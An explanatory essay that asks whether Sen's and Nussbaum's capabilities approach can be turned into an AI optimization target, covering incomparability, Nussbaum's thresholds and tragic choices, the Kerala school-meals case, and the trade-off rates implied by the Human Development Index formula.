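# Can a plural set of human capabilities be an AI system's optimization target?

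## What capabilities are and what an optimization target requires

The capabilities approach judges how well people's lives are going by what each person is really able to do and be, for example whether she can eat enough, learn to read, move about freely and take part in politics. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it from the 1970s on as an alternative to the older practices of judging a life by the person's resources or by how satisfied she is. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has since built a theory of justice on it, and others have applied it to public health, education and development policy. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) proposed judging AI tools by the opportunities they open or close for people.

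An optimizer is a procedure that searches through options for the one that does best by some rule. That rule is its optimization target, and very often it is a single number to make as large or as small as possible. Nussbaum (2011) argues in *Creating Capabilities* that health, bodily integrity, education and other capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, and that putting them on one numerical scale distorts them. She counts Sen as agreeing. If they are right, a single number is the wrong kind of target for a system meant to promote capabilities. But "differ in quality" can mean several things, and not all of them would prevent a system from optimizing for capabilities.

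### Capability and functioning

A functioning is what a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or voting. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person may value, whether or not she takes it. Sen's standard example, used in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. They are alike in the elementary functioning, since neither gets enough food, but they differ in capability, because the person who fasts could eat. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) gives the example of Gandhi, who was no better nourished than a famine victim when he fasted against British rule, but had quite different opportunities.

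"Real" rules out opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. Similarly, a bicycle gives little mobility to someone who hasn't learned to ride or has no passable roads, or to a woman who lives where custom is against women cycling. Sen calls factors like skills, roads and customs conversion factors, and they are his main reason for not measuring advantage by what people own.

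Sen formally represents a person's capability as a set. Each member of the set is a combination of functionings that she could have together, and she picks one member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who can hold a job that feeds her children or stay at home and look after them properly, but cannot do both. If 1 marks a functioning she achieves and 0 marks one she does not, with the job first and care second, her set is {(1,0), (0,1)}. A parent with good childcare nearby has the set {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}. A checklist that scores work and care separately gives both parents full marks, even though only the second can do both.

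Sen and Nussbaum think options have value in themselves. Standard economics, on Sen's account, values a set of options only by the option the person takes, so losing the others leaves her no worse off. By that measure, the fasting person loses nothing when the food runs out, but Sen thinks she loses something substantial.

Sen proposes describing outcomes more finely, so that "going without food when food was available" and "going without food when there was none" count as different outcomes and could receive different scores. But this weakens a common test of consistent choice, which requires that whoever picks an option from a large menu also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Sen's counterexample is a reader who prefers *The Times* to other papers and to no paper, but who would rather read nothing if the government banned all the others. Under the finer description she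 passes the test, but only because the same newspaper on a different menu now counts as a different option, so no choice could fail. An optimizer's target can therefore reflect freedom, but its designer has to score each choice together with its alternatives and can rely less on consistency in doing so.

### A comparison of lives, or a minimum owed to everyone

Sen and Nussbaum use the approach for different jobs, and the two jobs call for different targets.

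Sen wants to compare how well people live in different countries, or before and after a policy, and he argues that capabilities are the right thing to compare. He names many that matter (being well nourished, avoiding disease, moving about, taking part in public life) but declines to fix a list. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warns against building a "mausoleum" for a final list that would serve every purpose, partly because purposes differ and partly because people learn. In the India of 1947, he writes, it made sense to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but the internet changed that. Leaving a capability off a permanent list amounts to giving it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever happens later.

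Nussbaum aims to say what a just society owes each person, so she does fix a list of ten central capabilities. Each has a threshold, the minimum level that a society owes everyone. A society that cannot bring people up to two thresholds at once faces a tragic choice, in which every available option wrongs someone. The thresholds are for capabilities rather than functionings, so adults may decline to use a capability they have, though she allows compulsory functioning for children, as in schooling. Unlike Sen, she offers no overall assessment of the quality of life in a society. She explains that citizens with different religious and secular views have to be able to share her theory.

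Sen and Nussbaum have argued for years about the list of capabilities, and Nussbaum thinks Sen's version of the approach needs one to have any force on questions of justice. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, settles much of this dispute by separating the general approach, which cannot have one list for all uses, from particular theories built on it, each of which has to select capabilities somehow. Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about who should select them. Nussbaum relies on philosophical argument, while Sen wants the people affected by a policy to decide.

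For someone designing a target, the disagreement about numbers matters more than the one about lists. Sen accepts that an overall measure requires weighting capabilities against each other, a task he calls ["inescapably evaluational"](#).

He resists a formula that is never revised, since the right weights depend on circumstances. Food should count for more where people are dying of hunger, and shelter where they are well fed but sleep outdoors. Nussbaum objects more fundamentally to using a single scale at all. Her thresholds give a designer a target without such a scale, but only once somebody has set their levels, and Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear where she sets them.

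### Options, a ranking and a way to pick

An optimizer needs a set of options, a ranking of them, and a way to choose based on that ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car's planning software. The software's options are candidate paths for the next few moments. A cost function ranks them by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use, and the software picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios until the car drives acceptably. Wang observes that nobody claims the results express a defensible ethical judgment about risk.

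Turning several quantities into one number in this way is called scalarization. With capability levels *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

The weights set the trade-off rates. If nourishment has weight 2 and shelter has weight 1, two extra units of shelter make up for one lost unit of nourishment, however hungry the person already is. More complex formulas let the rate vary with the levels of nourishment and shelter, but they still set a rate for every combination of levels.

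Any objective that gives each option a single number, whether or not it is a weighted sum, also presupposes what decision theorists call completeness, which means that for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the objective ranks every pair of options, including pairs no one has ever thought about.

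Conversely, numbers can always represent a complete ranking of finitely many options if the ranking is also transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Equal options get the same number, and better options get higher ones. With infinitely many options, the ranking may also need to meet a continuity condition, which strict priority rules can violate.

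### Plural, incommensurable, incomparable

Whether capabilities violate completeness depends on which of several claims one makes about them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, shows how easily philosophers confuse these claims.

The mildest claim is that capabilities are plural. Being healthy is not just a way of being educated, and neither is an instance of some master value. An optimizer can accommodate this, since the car's cost function also has several distinct ingredients.

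A stronger claim is that capabilities are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement. The term comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer, and Chang makes a similar point about values: one thing can be better than another even if they lack a common unit. We can rank goods without being able to say how much they differ, or compare them only roughly. A ranking is enough for an optimizer that knows what each option will lead to, but one that is uncertain about outcomes has to average scores over the possibilities, and that average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful.

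Only the strongest claim contradicts completeness. Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. (Terminology varies: Wang calls this relation incommensurability, and Chang reserves "incomparable" for options between which no positive relation of value holds at all.)

When neither of two options seems better, the usual way to check whether they are equally good is the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one. Many people still find neither better after the improvement,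 which implies that the original careers were not equal.

Writing the comparisons as numbers shows the conflict with a single score. For any *u*, if *u*(law) = *u*(music) and *u*(law+) > *u*(law), then *u*(law+) > *u*(music).

The test applies to options, not kinds of goods. Wang points out that apples and oranges differ in kind, yet shoppers easily rank baskets of them. Whether a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges is incomparable with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges depends on how the two baskets compare, not on any general relation between apples and oranges. Likewise, health and political freedom differ in kind, but it doesn't follow that no policy affecting both can be better than another. A policy that greatly improves health and reduces political freedom only trivially may be plainly better than one that does neither.

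Incomparability may arise because more than one way of weighting the goods is reasonable, an explanation Wang takes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose any trade-off rate between 1 and 2 oranges per apple is acceptable. At a rate of 1, the baskets are worth 7 and 8 oranges, so the second wins. At a rate of 2, they are worth 10 and 9, so the first wins. Adding half an orange to the first basket changes neither result, as the small-improvement test requires. Adding two oranges makes the first basket win at both rates, and the choice is no longer hard. Wang suggests building agents that count one option as better only when several reward functions agree. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The proposal is untested, but it shows that the obstacle is the single score rather than the use of numbers.

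Not everyone accepts what the test seems to show. Some philosophers think that one career is better or the two are equal, but that we cannot tell which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Only the first view fully preserves the single score, because it implies a correct and complete ranking, though someone would still have to discover it. On Broome's view, there is no fact about exactly where the line falls, so a score that draws it sharply adds precision that the values do not have. If Chang is right, a single score cannot represent how the careers compare, because two scores can only be equal or one higher than the other.

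An agent can still choose when its ranking of options is incomplete. Sen distinguishes optimizing, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximizing, which means choosing an option that no other is better than. Maximizing does not require a complete ranking, so it permits either of Raz's careers. But a series of permitted choices can leave someone worse off. She might move from a musical career to a legal one that cannot be ranked against it, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Broome answers that when she chose law over the first musical career, she also rejected any worse one. To apply this answer, a machine would need to remember the options it has turned down.

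### Ways of turning capabilities into a target

Designers have several ways to turn many capabilities into a rule that a system can follow. The most familiar is a weighted score, which ranks every pair of options and commits the designer to a trade-off rate between each pair of capabilities.

A count of shortfalls is the number of capabilities in which a person falls below a set threshold, with a separate threshold for each capability. Nobody has to decide how much schooling is worth a year of health, but a plain count treats someone just under a threshold the same as someone far under it.

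Dominance ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. This requires no weights, but it often leaves many options undominated. Undominated options are not always incomparable. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be undominated, though no one finds the choice between them hard.

Thresholds can also be given lexical priority, meaning that other considerations count only when options are tied on the thresholds. Sen rejects such a strict order among capabilities because, if nourishment ranked above shelter, the smallest gain in nourishment would outweigh any gain in shelter. A threshold weakens this objection, since the priority ends once everyone has enough, but the objection still applies in full below the threshold.

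With a derived single measure, the system optimizes one quantity chosen to rise and fall with a person's capabilities, such as the number of different situations the person could still bring about. The designer then doesn't have to list the capabilities or weight them. But the quantity is a measurable proxy for what matters, so it is subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops tracking what it measured once people or systems optimize it.

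## Nussbaum's ten capabilities and the school-meals case in Kerala

Nussbaum's theory is the hardest version of the capabilities approach to turn into a score, because she rejects the exchanges between goods that a score depends on. Her ten central capabilities, much shortened, are:

1. Life: living out a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: freedom of movement, safety from violence, and choice in sex and reproduction.
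4. Senses, imagination and thought, which require education and freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having them treat one as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
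9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in politics) and material (owning property and seeking work on equal terms).

The items overlap by design. Nussbaum thinks that practical reason and affiliation are part of the other eight. A government that feeds people well but gives them no say over their own diet and health is, in her view, looking after them as if they were infants. A designer who scored food and choice separately would miss this, because how people get food affects whether they have the capability at all.

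### Why more of one capability cannot make up for less of another

Nussbaum argues that a nation cannot meet the need for one capability by giving people a large amount of another, or by giving them money. If a government violates a citizen's constitutional right to practise her religion, for example, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and safe.

In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum cites field studies in which Jean Drèze and Sen found that economic growth in Indian states did not lead to better health care and education. Those studies support the claim that money does not produce health by itself, but they don't show whether enough of one good could ever make up for the lack of another. Nussbaum bases her stronger claim, that it could not, on an idea of what a life worthy of human dignity requires.

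Her minimum is easy to write down. If *c*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s level of capability *j*, and *t*ⱼ is the threshold for that capability, a minimally just society needs

*c*ᵢⱼ ≥ *t*ⱼ for every person *i* and every capability *j*.

Unlike in a weighted sum, gains elsewhere cannot make up for failing even one inequality here. But the condition only separates societies that pass from those that fail. It does not rank the failing ones, which is a serious gap if every society fails.

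The condition covers every person because Nussbaum treats each person as an end. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, identifies this as the highest principle of her theory. It forbids using some people as tools for the capabilities of others, and it rules out averaging across people. Policies that support "the family" as a unit can violate it, since a household may have enough food while one of its daughters goes hungry. Feelings of shared success don't satisfy the principle either. Nussbaum notes that many poor people in the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in the state's development even though they gain little from it.

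### A child's wages or her schooling

Nussbaum's main example of a tragic choice comes from India, where poor parents may need a child's wages to survive, but the child needs school. The newspaper Kerala Kaumudi (2025) describes the same conflict in Kerala's past. Poor families took children out of school early to work or to help their parents at work. Some poor children who stayed drank tap water for lunch among classmates who had brought food.

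In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) thinks that asking how to trade the two goods off, as an economist naturally would, leaves out a question. She separates the obvious question, which is what to do, from the tragic question, which is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses of each option in a common unit and picks the option with the largest net gain. She accepts that it helps with the obvious question, but it does not help anyone pose the tragic one, and it often hides the tragic question by making the obvious one seem like the only one.

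A large enough gain elsewhere makes up for any ordinary cost. A tragic cost is one that nobody in a fully just society would have to bear, so it remains a wrong even when imposing it is the right decision.

Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day to survive. The parents earn 80, and their daughter could earn 30. If she works, the family has 110 rupees, but she gets no schooling. If she goes to school, the family has 80 and goes hungry. A cost-benefit optimizer given these two options prices a day of school and a day of hunger, then picks the option with the higher net value. Different prices can change its choice, but either option leaves the child without school or the family without enough food.

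According to Nussbaum, Kerala solved this problem by offering flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that more than made up for the children's lost wages. If the meal is worth 35 rupees to the family in the example, the family has the equivalent of 115 rupees and the child is in school. This option dominates both of the earlier ones, so choosing it doesn't require putting a price on schooling. In the notation used earlier for the single parent, it adds (1,1) to the family's set {(1,0), (0,1)}.

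A defender of cost-benefit analysis could fairly reply that the analyst could have listed school meals as a third option. The method would then have chosen them. A weaker version of Nussbaum's point still holds, because an optimizer returns the best of the options it has, and its output looks the same whether that option is good or only the less terrible of two. A system that also checked each option against the thresholds would report that both had failed, which would give someone a reason to look for a third. The check would not find that third option, which people in Kerala had to think of and fund themselves.

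Sometimes a rule creates the conflict, and then the first step is to question the rule. In Nussbaum's American example, welfare rules require a poor single mother to take full-time work even when she can't find good childcare. A cost-benefit comparison of her two options would take the rule as given.

### What the meals achieved

The historical record supports only part of this story. According to the news site Inmathi (2023), some schools in Madras served meals from 1920 to raise enrolment, Tamil Nadu had a statewide scheme from 1956, and Kerala launched its own only in 1984. The Supreme Court made school meals a national requirement in November 2001. Nussbaum describes the requirement as covering all government schools, but IDR's *The correlation between midday meals and learning outcomes* reports that it applied only to primary schools, both government and government-funded. Each meal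 had to contain at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein. Some states took until 2006 to comply.

The delays let researchers compare places that had started serving meals with places that had not. Jayaraman and Simroth (2015), in *The Impact of School Lunches on Primary School Enrollment*, used them to isolate the effect of a scheme that feeds 120 million children. *The impact of school lunches on school enrolment*, which relies on the same court order, links the meals to a 25 per cent rise in class 1 enrolment. It reports no evidence that they closed the overall gaps between girls and boys or between castes. That is a significant limitation for a theory that counts each person, even though enrolment rose.

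How schools provide meals also seems to matter. Afridi studied schools as they moved to cooked meals and found that average monthly attendance rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Girls' attendance rose most, but girls attended in the morning and boys in the afternoon, so the meals may simply have come at a better time for the girls. The gains were concentrated in schools with varied menus.

The evidence on learning is harder to interpret. IDR cites a study by Chakraborty and Jayaraman in which children with 52 months of exposure to the meals scored almost three times as high on tests, on average, as children with four months. But children with 52 months of meals have also had more than four years of school, so food is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

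These national findings don't test Nussbaum's strongest claims, which are about Kerala. She writes that the meal more than offset the lost wages and that the programme virtually wiped out illiteracy in the state. One lunch seems to be worth much less than a day's pay, so the flexible hours, which could let a child keep some of her work, may have mattered as much as the food. Nussbaum also gives the programme too much credit for literacy. Most people over 45 when her book came out in 2011 were past school age before Kerala served its first meals under the scheme, so those who could read had learned some other way.

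The new option also needs money every year. In September 2023, Inmathi reported that almost all the head teachers in charge of Kerala's school meals were deep in debt because they had been paying for the meals themselves for four months. The scheme covered more than three million pupils. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013), in *On Fertile Functionings*, stress that people need to be able to sustain what they have and to live without the worry of losing it. Nussbaum calls this capability security. If a target counted only meals served, results could have looked good throughout those four months despite the head teachers' debts.

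### An option can be better and still be wrong

Sen also uses tragic cases against standard economics. As Nussbaum reports his view, neither option in a tragic case ranks above the other, so any good ordering of outcomes will be incomplete. She agrees that the demand for a complete ordering is probably misguided, but she denies that every tragic choice lacks a better option. Her example is Eteocles in Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, who chooses to kill his brother rather than let the whole city be destroyed. Losing the city would clearly have been worse, but killing his brother was still a horrible wrong.

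A ban on compensation concerns what we owe people, so it doesn't imply that no ranking exists. The city's survival gives Eteocles sufficient reason to act, but it doesn't cancel what he owed his brother.

An optimizer could rank his two options correctly by giving each a single number, say 5 and 3, but a choice between two pleasant holidays could get the same numbers. To distinguish the two cases, a system would need a separate record of the entitlements each option violates. That record would not change which option the system picks from a fixed set. It would matter only if somebody acted on it, by making amends or by changing the options for next time.

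### When resources run out

Kerala's problem had a solution that a relatively poor state could afford. The legal scholar Mark Stein thinks Nussbaum relies too much on cases like this. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, points out that some people will die young however much is spent on them, so no country can bring everyone up to the threshold for life. Yet spending on another doctor, hospital or research project can often help a little. Stein calls claims to such spending insatiable entitlements. If people below a threshold have absolute priority over all interests above it, these claims could absorb a country's entire wealth.

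Stein reads the priority as absolute, and most of Nussbaum's statements support this reading. Nussbaum is slightly more cautious in *The Costs of Tragedy*, where she writes of "an extremely strong case" for ruling out options that violate an entitlement when other options do not. Most of the problem would remain even if the priority were slightly weaker.

Insatiable entitlements also mean that people below the thresholds will always be competing with one another for resources, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Stein finds no principle in Nussbaum for settling these conflicts, and gives an example in which a society can help A, or B, or C and D together:

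| Person | Years short of a normal lifespan without help | Years short with help | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rule that maximizes years of life helps A, one that favours the worst off helps B, and one that brings as many people as possible up to the threshold helps C and D, who are already close to it. All three rules respect the threshold in some sense, and Nussbaum doesn't choose between them. Differences between capabilities can't explain why she doesn't, since everyone in the example lacks the same one.

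Nussbaum answers in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which Stein quotes, that when a nation cannot secure everything, what to do next is "a purely practical question". In her view, the question of justice is already settled, because the nation has fallen short. Stein replies that who receives a scarce organ is surely a question of justice. His objection is decisive for anyone building an optimizer, because the system has to answer the practical question.

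Nussbaum offers partial guidance. In *Creating Capabilities* she says that society should immediately move people closer to a threshold even if it cannot yet get them over it, for instance by giving all children primary schooling before it can afford to give them all secondary schooling. In the Ethos interview she endorses an American court's answer to the claim that a school system could not afford to educate children with disabilities. The court held that the system's inefficiencies must not weigh more heavily on one group of children than on another. That principle limits how a shortage can be shared out, but it would not settle the choice among A, B, C and D.

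Stein suspects that Nussbaum is implicitly using a utilitarian rule, which directs resources to whoever will benefit most. Nussbaum supports expensive special education in rich countries but recommends universal primary education in poor ones, and Stein thinks only a comparison of benefits can justify the difference. That inference is plausible, but a rule of moving as many children as possible towards the threshold would give the same advice if the money for one child's personal assistant could pay a teacher for thirty.

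### Setting the thresholds

A nation could avoid some tragic conflicts by setting its thresholds lower. Nussbaum warns that if they are too high, such conflicts will be everywhere and no amount of ingenuity will resolve them, but that a nation can easily meet thresholds that are too low while giving people less than dignity requires. She wants levels that are "aspirational but not utopian", and she leaves the exact figures to each nation's constitution, courts and legislators. The Indian court's 300-calorie requirement is one such figure. It covers what a school must serve, so a school can meet it even if its pupils are poorly nourished.

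A threshold would have to be very low to solve Stein's problem, because almost everybody would have to be able to reach it. Nussbaum considers the alternative, a lower threshold for some people, in the case of Sesha, a woman with severe intellectual disabilities whose mother, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, has written about her life. Nussbaum accepts that Sesha cannot reach every threshold, but rejects a separate standard because it would give society "an easy way of getting off the hook". She thinks society should give Sesha as many of the capabilities as it can directly, and others through a guardian. This is a good argument about politics, since a lower standard would hide unmet claims, including ones that society could have met with effort, but it doesn't determine how much society should spend.

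Another difficulty is that some thresholds depend on what other people have. Half a vote is too little political power for women if men get a whole one, even though it might look like a reasonable minimum on its own. Nussbaum therefore requires equality for voting and religious freedom, but she thinks decent, ample housing may be enough even if some people have better houses. For capabilities that require equality, a designer cannot set a fixed number as the threshold without looking at everyone else's level.

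Crocker argues that Nussbaum does not show that dignity requires the particular items on her list, such as play or control over one's environment. If dignity doesn't determine the items, it is unlikely to determine their thresholds, and people have to set them through a political process in which they weigh costs. Nussbaum accepts some of this. Stein quotes her as saying that each threshold should be set with the other capabilities in mind. Raising the school-leaving age takes money that could have paid for clinics, so whoever sets the thresholds for schooling and health is comparing the two. The ban on compensation applies only once the thresholds are set, so it does not prevent trade-offs in setting them.

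### Starting with fertile capabilities

A society that cannot do everything at once has to choose where to start. Wolff and de-Shalit proposed a way to choose in *Disadvantage* (2007), and Nussbaum largely adopts it. A fertile functioning is an achievement in one area that tends to bring benefits in others, and their likely example is supportive friendships. A corrosive disadvantage is a lack in one area that spreads to others, and their examples are drug addiction and homelessness. They want public policy to give priority to building fertile functionings and preventing corrosive disadvantages.

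Nussbaum complains that they blur functioning and capability, so it is unclear whether the benefit comes from having friends or from being able to make them. Her example is Vasanti, a poor woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from a women's organisation meant she did not have to go back to him. It also gave her work, friendships, a part in politics and more self-respect. Access to credit was fertile for her, though it might not be for someone else.

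This priority reintroduces a kind of trade-off. A government that spends on credit before play is ranking the two, and a planner could turn that ranking into weights. The weights would be unusual because they would depend on how much each capability helps to produce the others, which researchers can investigate, rather than on a judgment that credit is worth more than play. Nussbaum insists that every capability still matters in its own right and that everyone should rise above all ten thresholds, so people who have to wait for a less fertile capability keep their claim to it.

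Giving priority to fertile capabilities works well within a single life, since Vasanti's loan helped her get the other things she lacked. It is harder to defend when one person waits so that another can gain. Sesha made wonderful progress in the first months of a programme for children with developmental delays, but after several years her improvements were minimal. A planner who looked only for fertile spending would keep finding better uses for the money and might never spend it on Sesha. Nussbaum would reject that result because Sesha is an end in herself, but the priority for fertile capabilities does not prevent it.

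## How the Human Development Index trades years of life against income

The best-known weighted score for capabilities is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It ranks countries by a score from 0 to 1 that combines health, education and income. In UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), Guyana and Sri Lanka both score 0.776 for 2023. Guyana's income per person was almost four times Sri Lanka's, but Sri Lankans could expect to live 7.3 years longer, and adults there had about two more years of schooling. Such different countries can tie only because the formula implies a trade-off rate between income and years of life, although it does not state that rate.

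### From years and dollars to a single number

The index measures health by life expectancy at birth. It measures education by the average years of schooling adults have had and the years a child starting school can expect. It measures the standard of living by gross national income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. All four indicators are national averages, and they record what people achieve or receive rather than what they could choose. UNDP treats them as proxies for capabilities.

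Years and dollars can't be added together, so UNDP first rescales each indicator to run from 0 at a lower bound to 1 at an upper bound. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these bounds:

| Indicator | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling of children | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
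| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

These bounds seem not to have changed since. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives India's figures from the latest edition, and applying the bounds to them yields the country's new score of 0.700 to within rounding.

UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower one in the twentieth century, and the minimum income at $100 because economies near that level produce a good deal that official figures miss. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score. Nine countries were over that limit in 2023.

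Income enters as a logarithm, on the reasoning that each extra dollar does less than the last to expand what people can do. A rise from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore counts the same as one from $10,000 to $20,000. If *L* is life expectancy, *Y* is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm, the health index *H* and the income index *M* are

*H* = (*L* − 20) / 65

*M* = ln(*Y*/100) / ln(750),

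where 750 is the upper income bound divided by the lower one. The education index *E* is the plain average of the two rescaled schooling indicators.

UNDP uses Benin as a worked example. A life expectancy of 60.8 years gives *H* = 0.628, schooling gives *E* = 0.396, and an income of $3,806 gives *M* = 0.550. Until 2010 UNDP combined the three indices with an arithmetic mean, (*H* + *E* + *M*)/3, which would give Benin 0.525. Since then it has used the geometric mean, the cube root of *H* × *E* × *M*, which gives 0.515. The geometric mean is lower whenever the indices differ, and the gap widens as they differ more. UNDP switched because an arithmetic mean makes the three indices perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in the income index always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the health index, however short people's lives already are.

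### The value of a year

The trade-off rate here is the extra income per person that keeps the score the same when life expectancy falls by a year. It equals the effect of a small change in *L* on the score divided by the effect of a small change in *Y*.

Under the arithmetic mean, an extra year adds 1/65 to the health index and an extra dollar adds 1/(*Y* × ln 750) to the income index. Each index counts for a third of the score, so the thirds cancel:

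value of a year = *Y* × ln(750) / 65 ≈ 0.102 × *Y*.

A year is worth about 10 per cent of income in every country.

Under the geometric mean, the proportional change in each index is what counts. An extra year raises *H* by the proportion 1/(*L* − 20), and an extra dollar raises *M* by the proportion 1/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/100)), so

value of a year = *Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20).

Education has dropped out, and so have both upper bounds. The countries at the bottom and top of UNDP's ranking for 2023 show how much the choice of mean matters:

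| | South Sudan | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 57.6 years | 82.7 years |
| Income per person | $688 | $69,117 |
| Value of a year, arithmetic mean | $70 (10.2% of income) | $7,040 (10.2%) |
| Value of a year, geometric mean | $35 (5.1%) | $7,210 (10.4%) |

These rates hold for small changes. To make up for the loss of a whole year of life expectancy, South Sudan would need about $37 more income per person.

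Dividing the second formula by the first gives *M*/*H*, so switching to the geometric mean multiplies the old value of a year by that ratio. This lowers the value wherever a country's income index is below its health index. South Sudan's income index is 0.29 and its health index is 0.58, so the switch halves the value of a year there. The geometric mean gives priority to whichever dimension is further behind, which in South Sudan is income.

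But which dimension is further behind depends on where each scale starts. Moving the lower bounds, with the same data, gives quite different values under the geometric mean:

| Lower bounds | A year in South Sudan | A year in Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years and $100 (current) | $35 | $7,210 |
| 20 years and $10 | $77 | $9,750 |
| 20 years and $500 | $6 | $5,430 |
| 40 years and $100 | $75 | $10,580 |

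Every one of these bounds lies below the figures for all the countries UNDP ranks, so the data rule none of them out.

Bounds also matter under the arithmetic mean because they set the width of each scale. If UNDP raised the upper bound for life expectancy from 85 to 100 years, an extra year would add 1/80 to the health index instead of 1/65. The value of that year would fall from 10.2 to 8.3 per cent of income in every country, even though the dimensions would still have equal weights.

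With a geometric mean, a zero in one dimension makes the whole score zero. The economist Marc Fleurbaey concludes in *On Human Development Indicators* (2018) that the lower bound of each dimension should therefore mark a level so catastrophic that nothing in the other dimensions matters any more. UNDP justifies its bounds differently. It starts the schooling scale at zero years because societies can subsist without formal education, which is almost the opposite of a catastrophe. Fleurbaey points out that someone who cannot read may still have a rich life, and suggests starting the scale at a negative number of years to allow for what children learn from their families.

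### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, calculated the trade-off rates soon after UNDP changed the formula, using the data and bounds of the time. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he found that the index's implied value of an extra year of life was $0.51 in Zimbabwe (less than 0.3 per cent of average income there), $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. Moving to the geometric mean had reduced the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries, and the new bounds alone would not have caused such a large fall.

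The Zimbabwean figure is extreme because the country's income was barely above the lower bound, where the logarithm in the formula is close to zero. Ravallion is still right that shortening the average life in Zimbabwe by a year while raising income by 52 cents a head would have counted as an improvement in human development.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion summarizes and answers a defense of the 2010 index by Francisco Rodríguez, one of the economists responsible for it. Rodríguez held that the trade-offs are irrelevant to the index and that it is incorrect to calculate them in money. Ravallion replied that Rodríguez also criticized the old index for treating its components as perfect substitutes, which is a complaint about its trade-offs. The reply seems right. An index with odd trade-off rates may do little harm if people use it only to compare countries, but an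 optimizer acts on those rates whether or not its designer thinks they are meaningful.

Rodríguez also suggested that the low dollar values simply reflect the declining weight on income: a dollar counts for much more in a poor country, so it takes fewer dollars to match a year of life. This explains much of the gap between countries, since a year is already worth $7,040 in Iceland and only $70 in South Sudan with logged income and the old arithmetic mean. It doesn't explain South Sudan's further drop from $70 to $35, which comes from the geometric mean and is what Ravallion objected to.

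Rodríguez disputed a separate charge, that the index is biased against Africa by design, in *what the new hdi tells us about africa*, on the site of New York University's Development Research Institute. Ravallion's calculations give the charge some support. With the data held constant, the switch to the geometric mean considerably lowered the scores of countries already near the bottom, and a disproportionate number of those are in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez published a longer defence with Jeni Klugman and Hyung-Jin Choi in the *Journal of Economic Inequality* in 2011, and Ravallion answered that too.

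Fleurbaey's defence is probably better. Most people would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so it is reasonable for an extra year to add less to Zimbabwe's score. It doesn't follow that saving lives in Zimbabwe is less urgent. Urgency depends on a further function that combines countries' scores and gives more weight to the worse off, and UNDP publishes the scores but no such function.

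Fleurbaey also thinks that development should be balanced, and that a country with a very high income from natural resources should lose points if it neglects social policies. Guyana, whose income has risen sharply with its oil exports, is an example. The arithmetic mean would put it ahead of Sri Lanka, by 0.784 to 0.780, but the geometric mean removes that lead.

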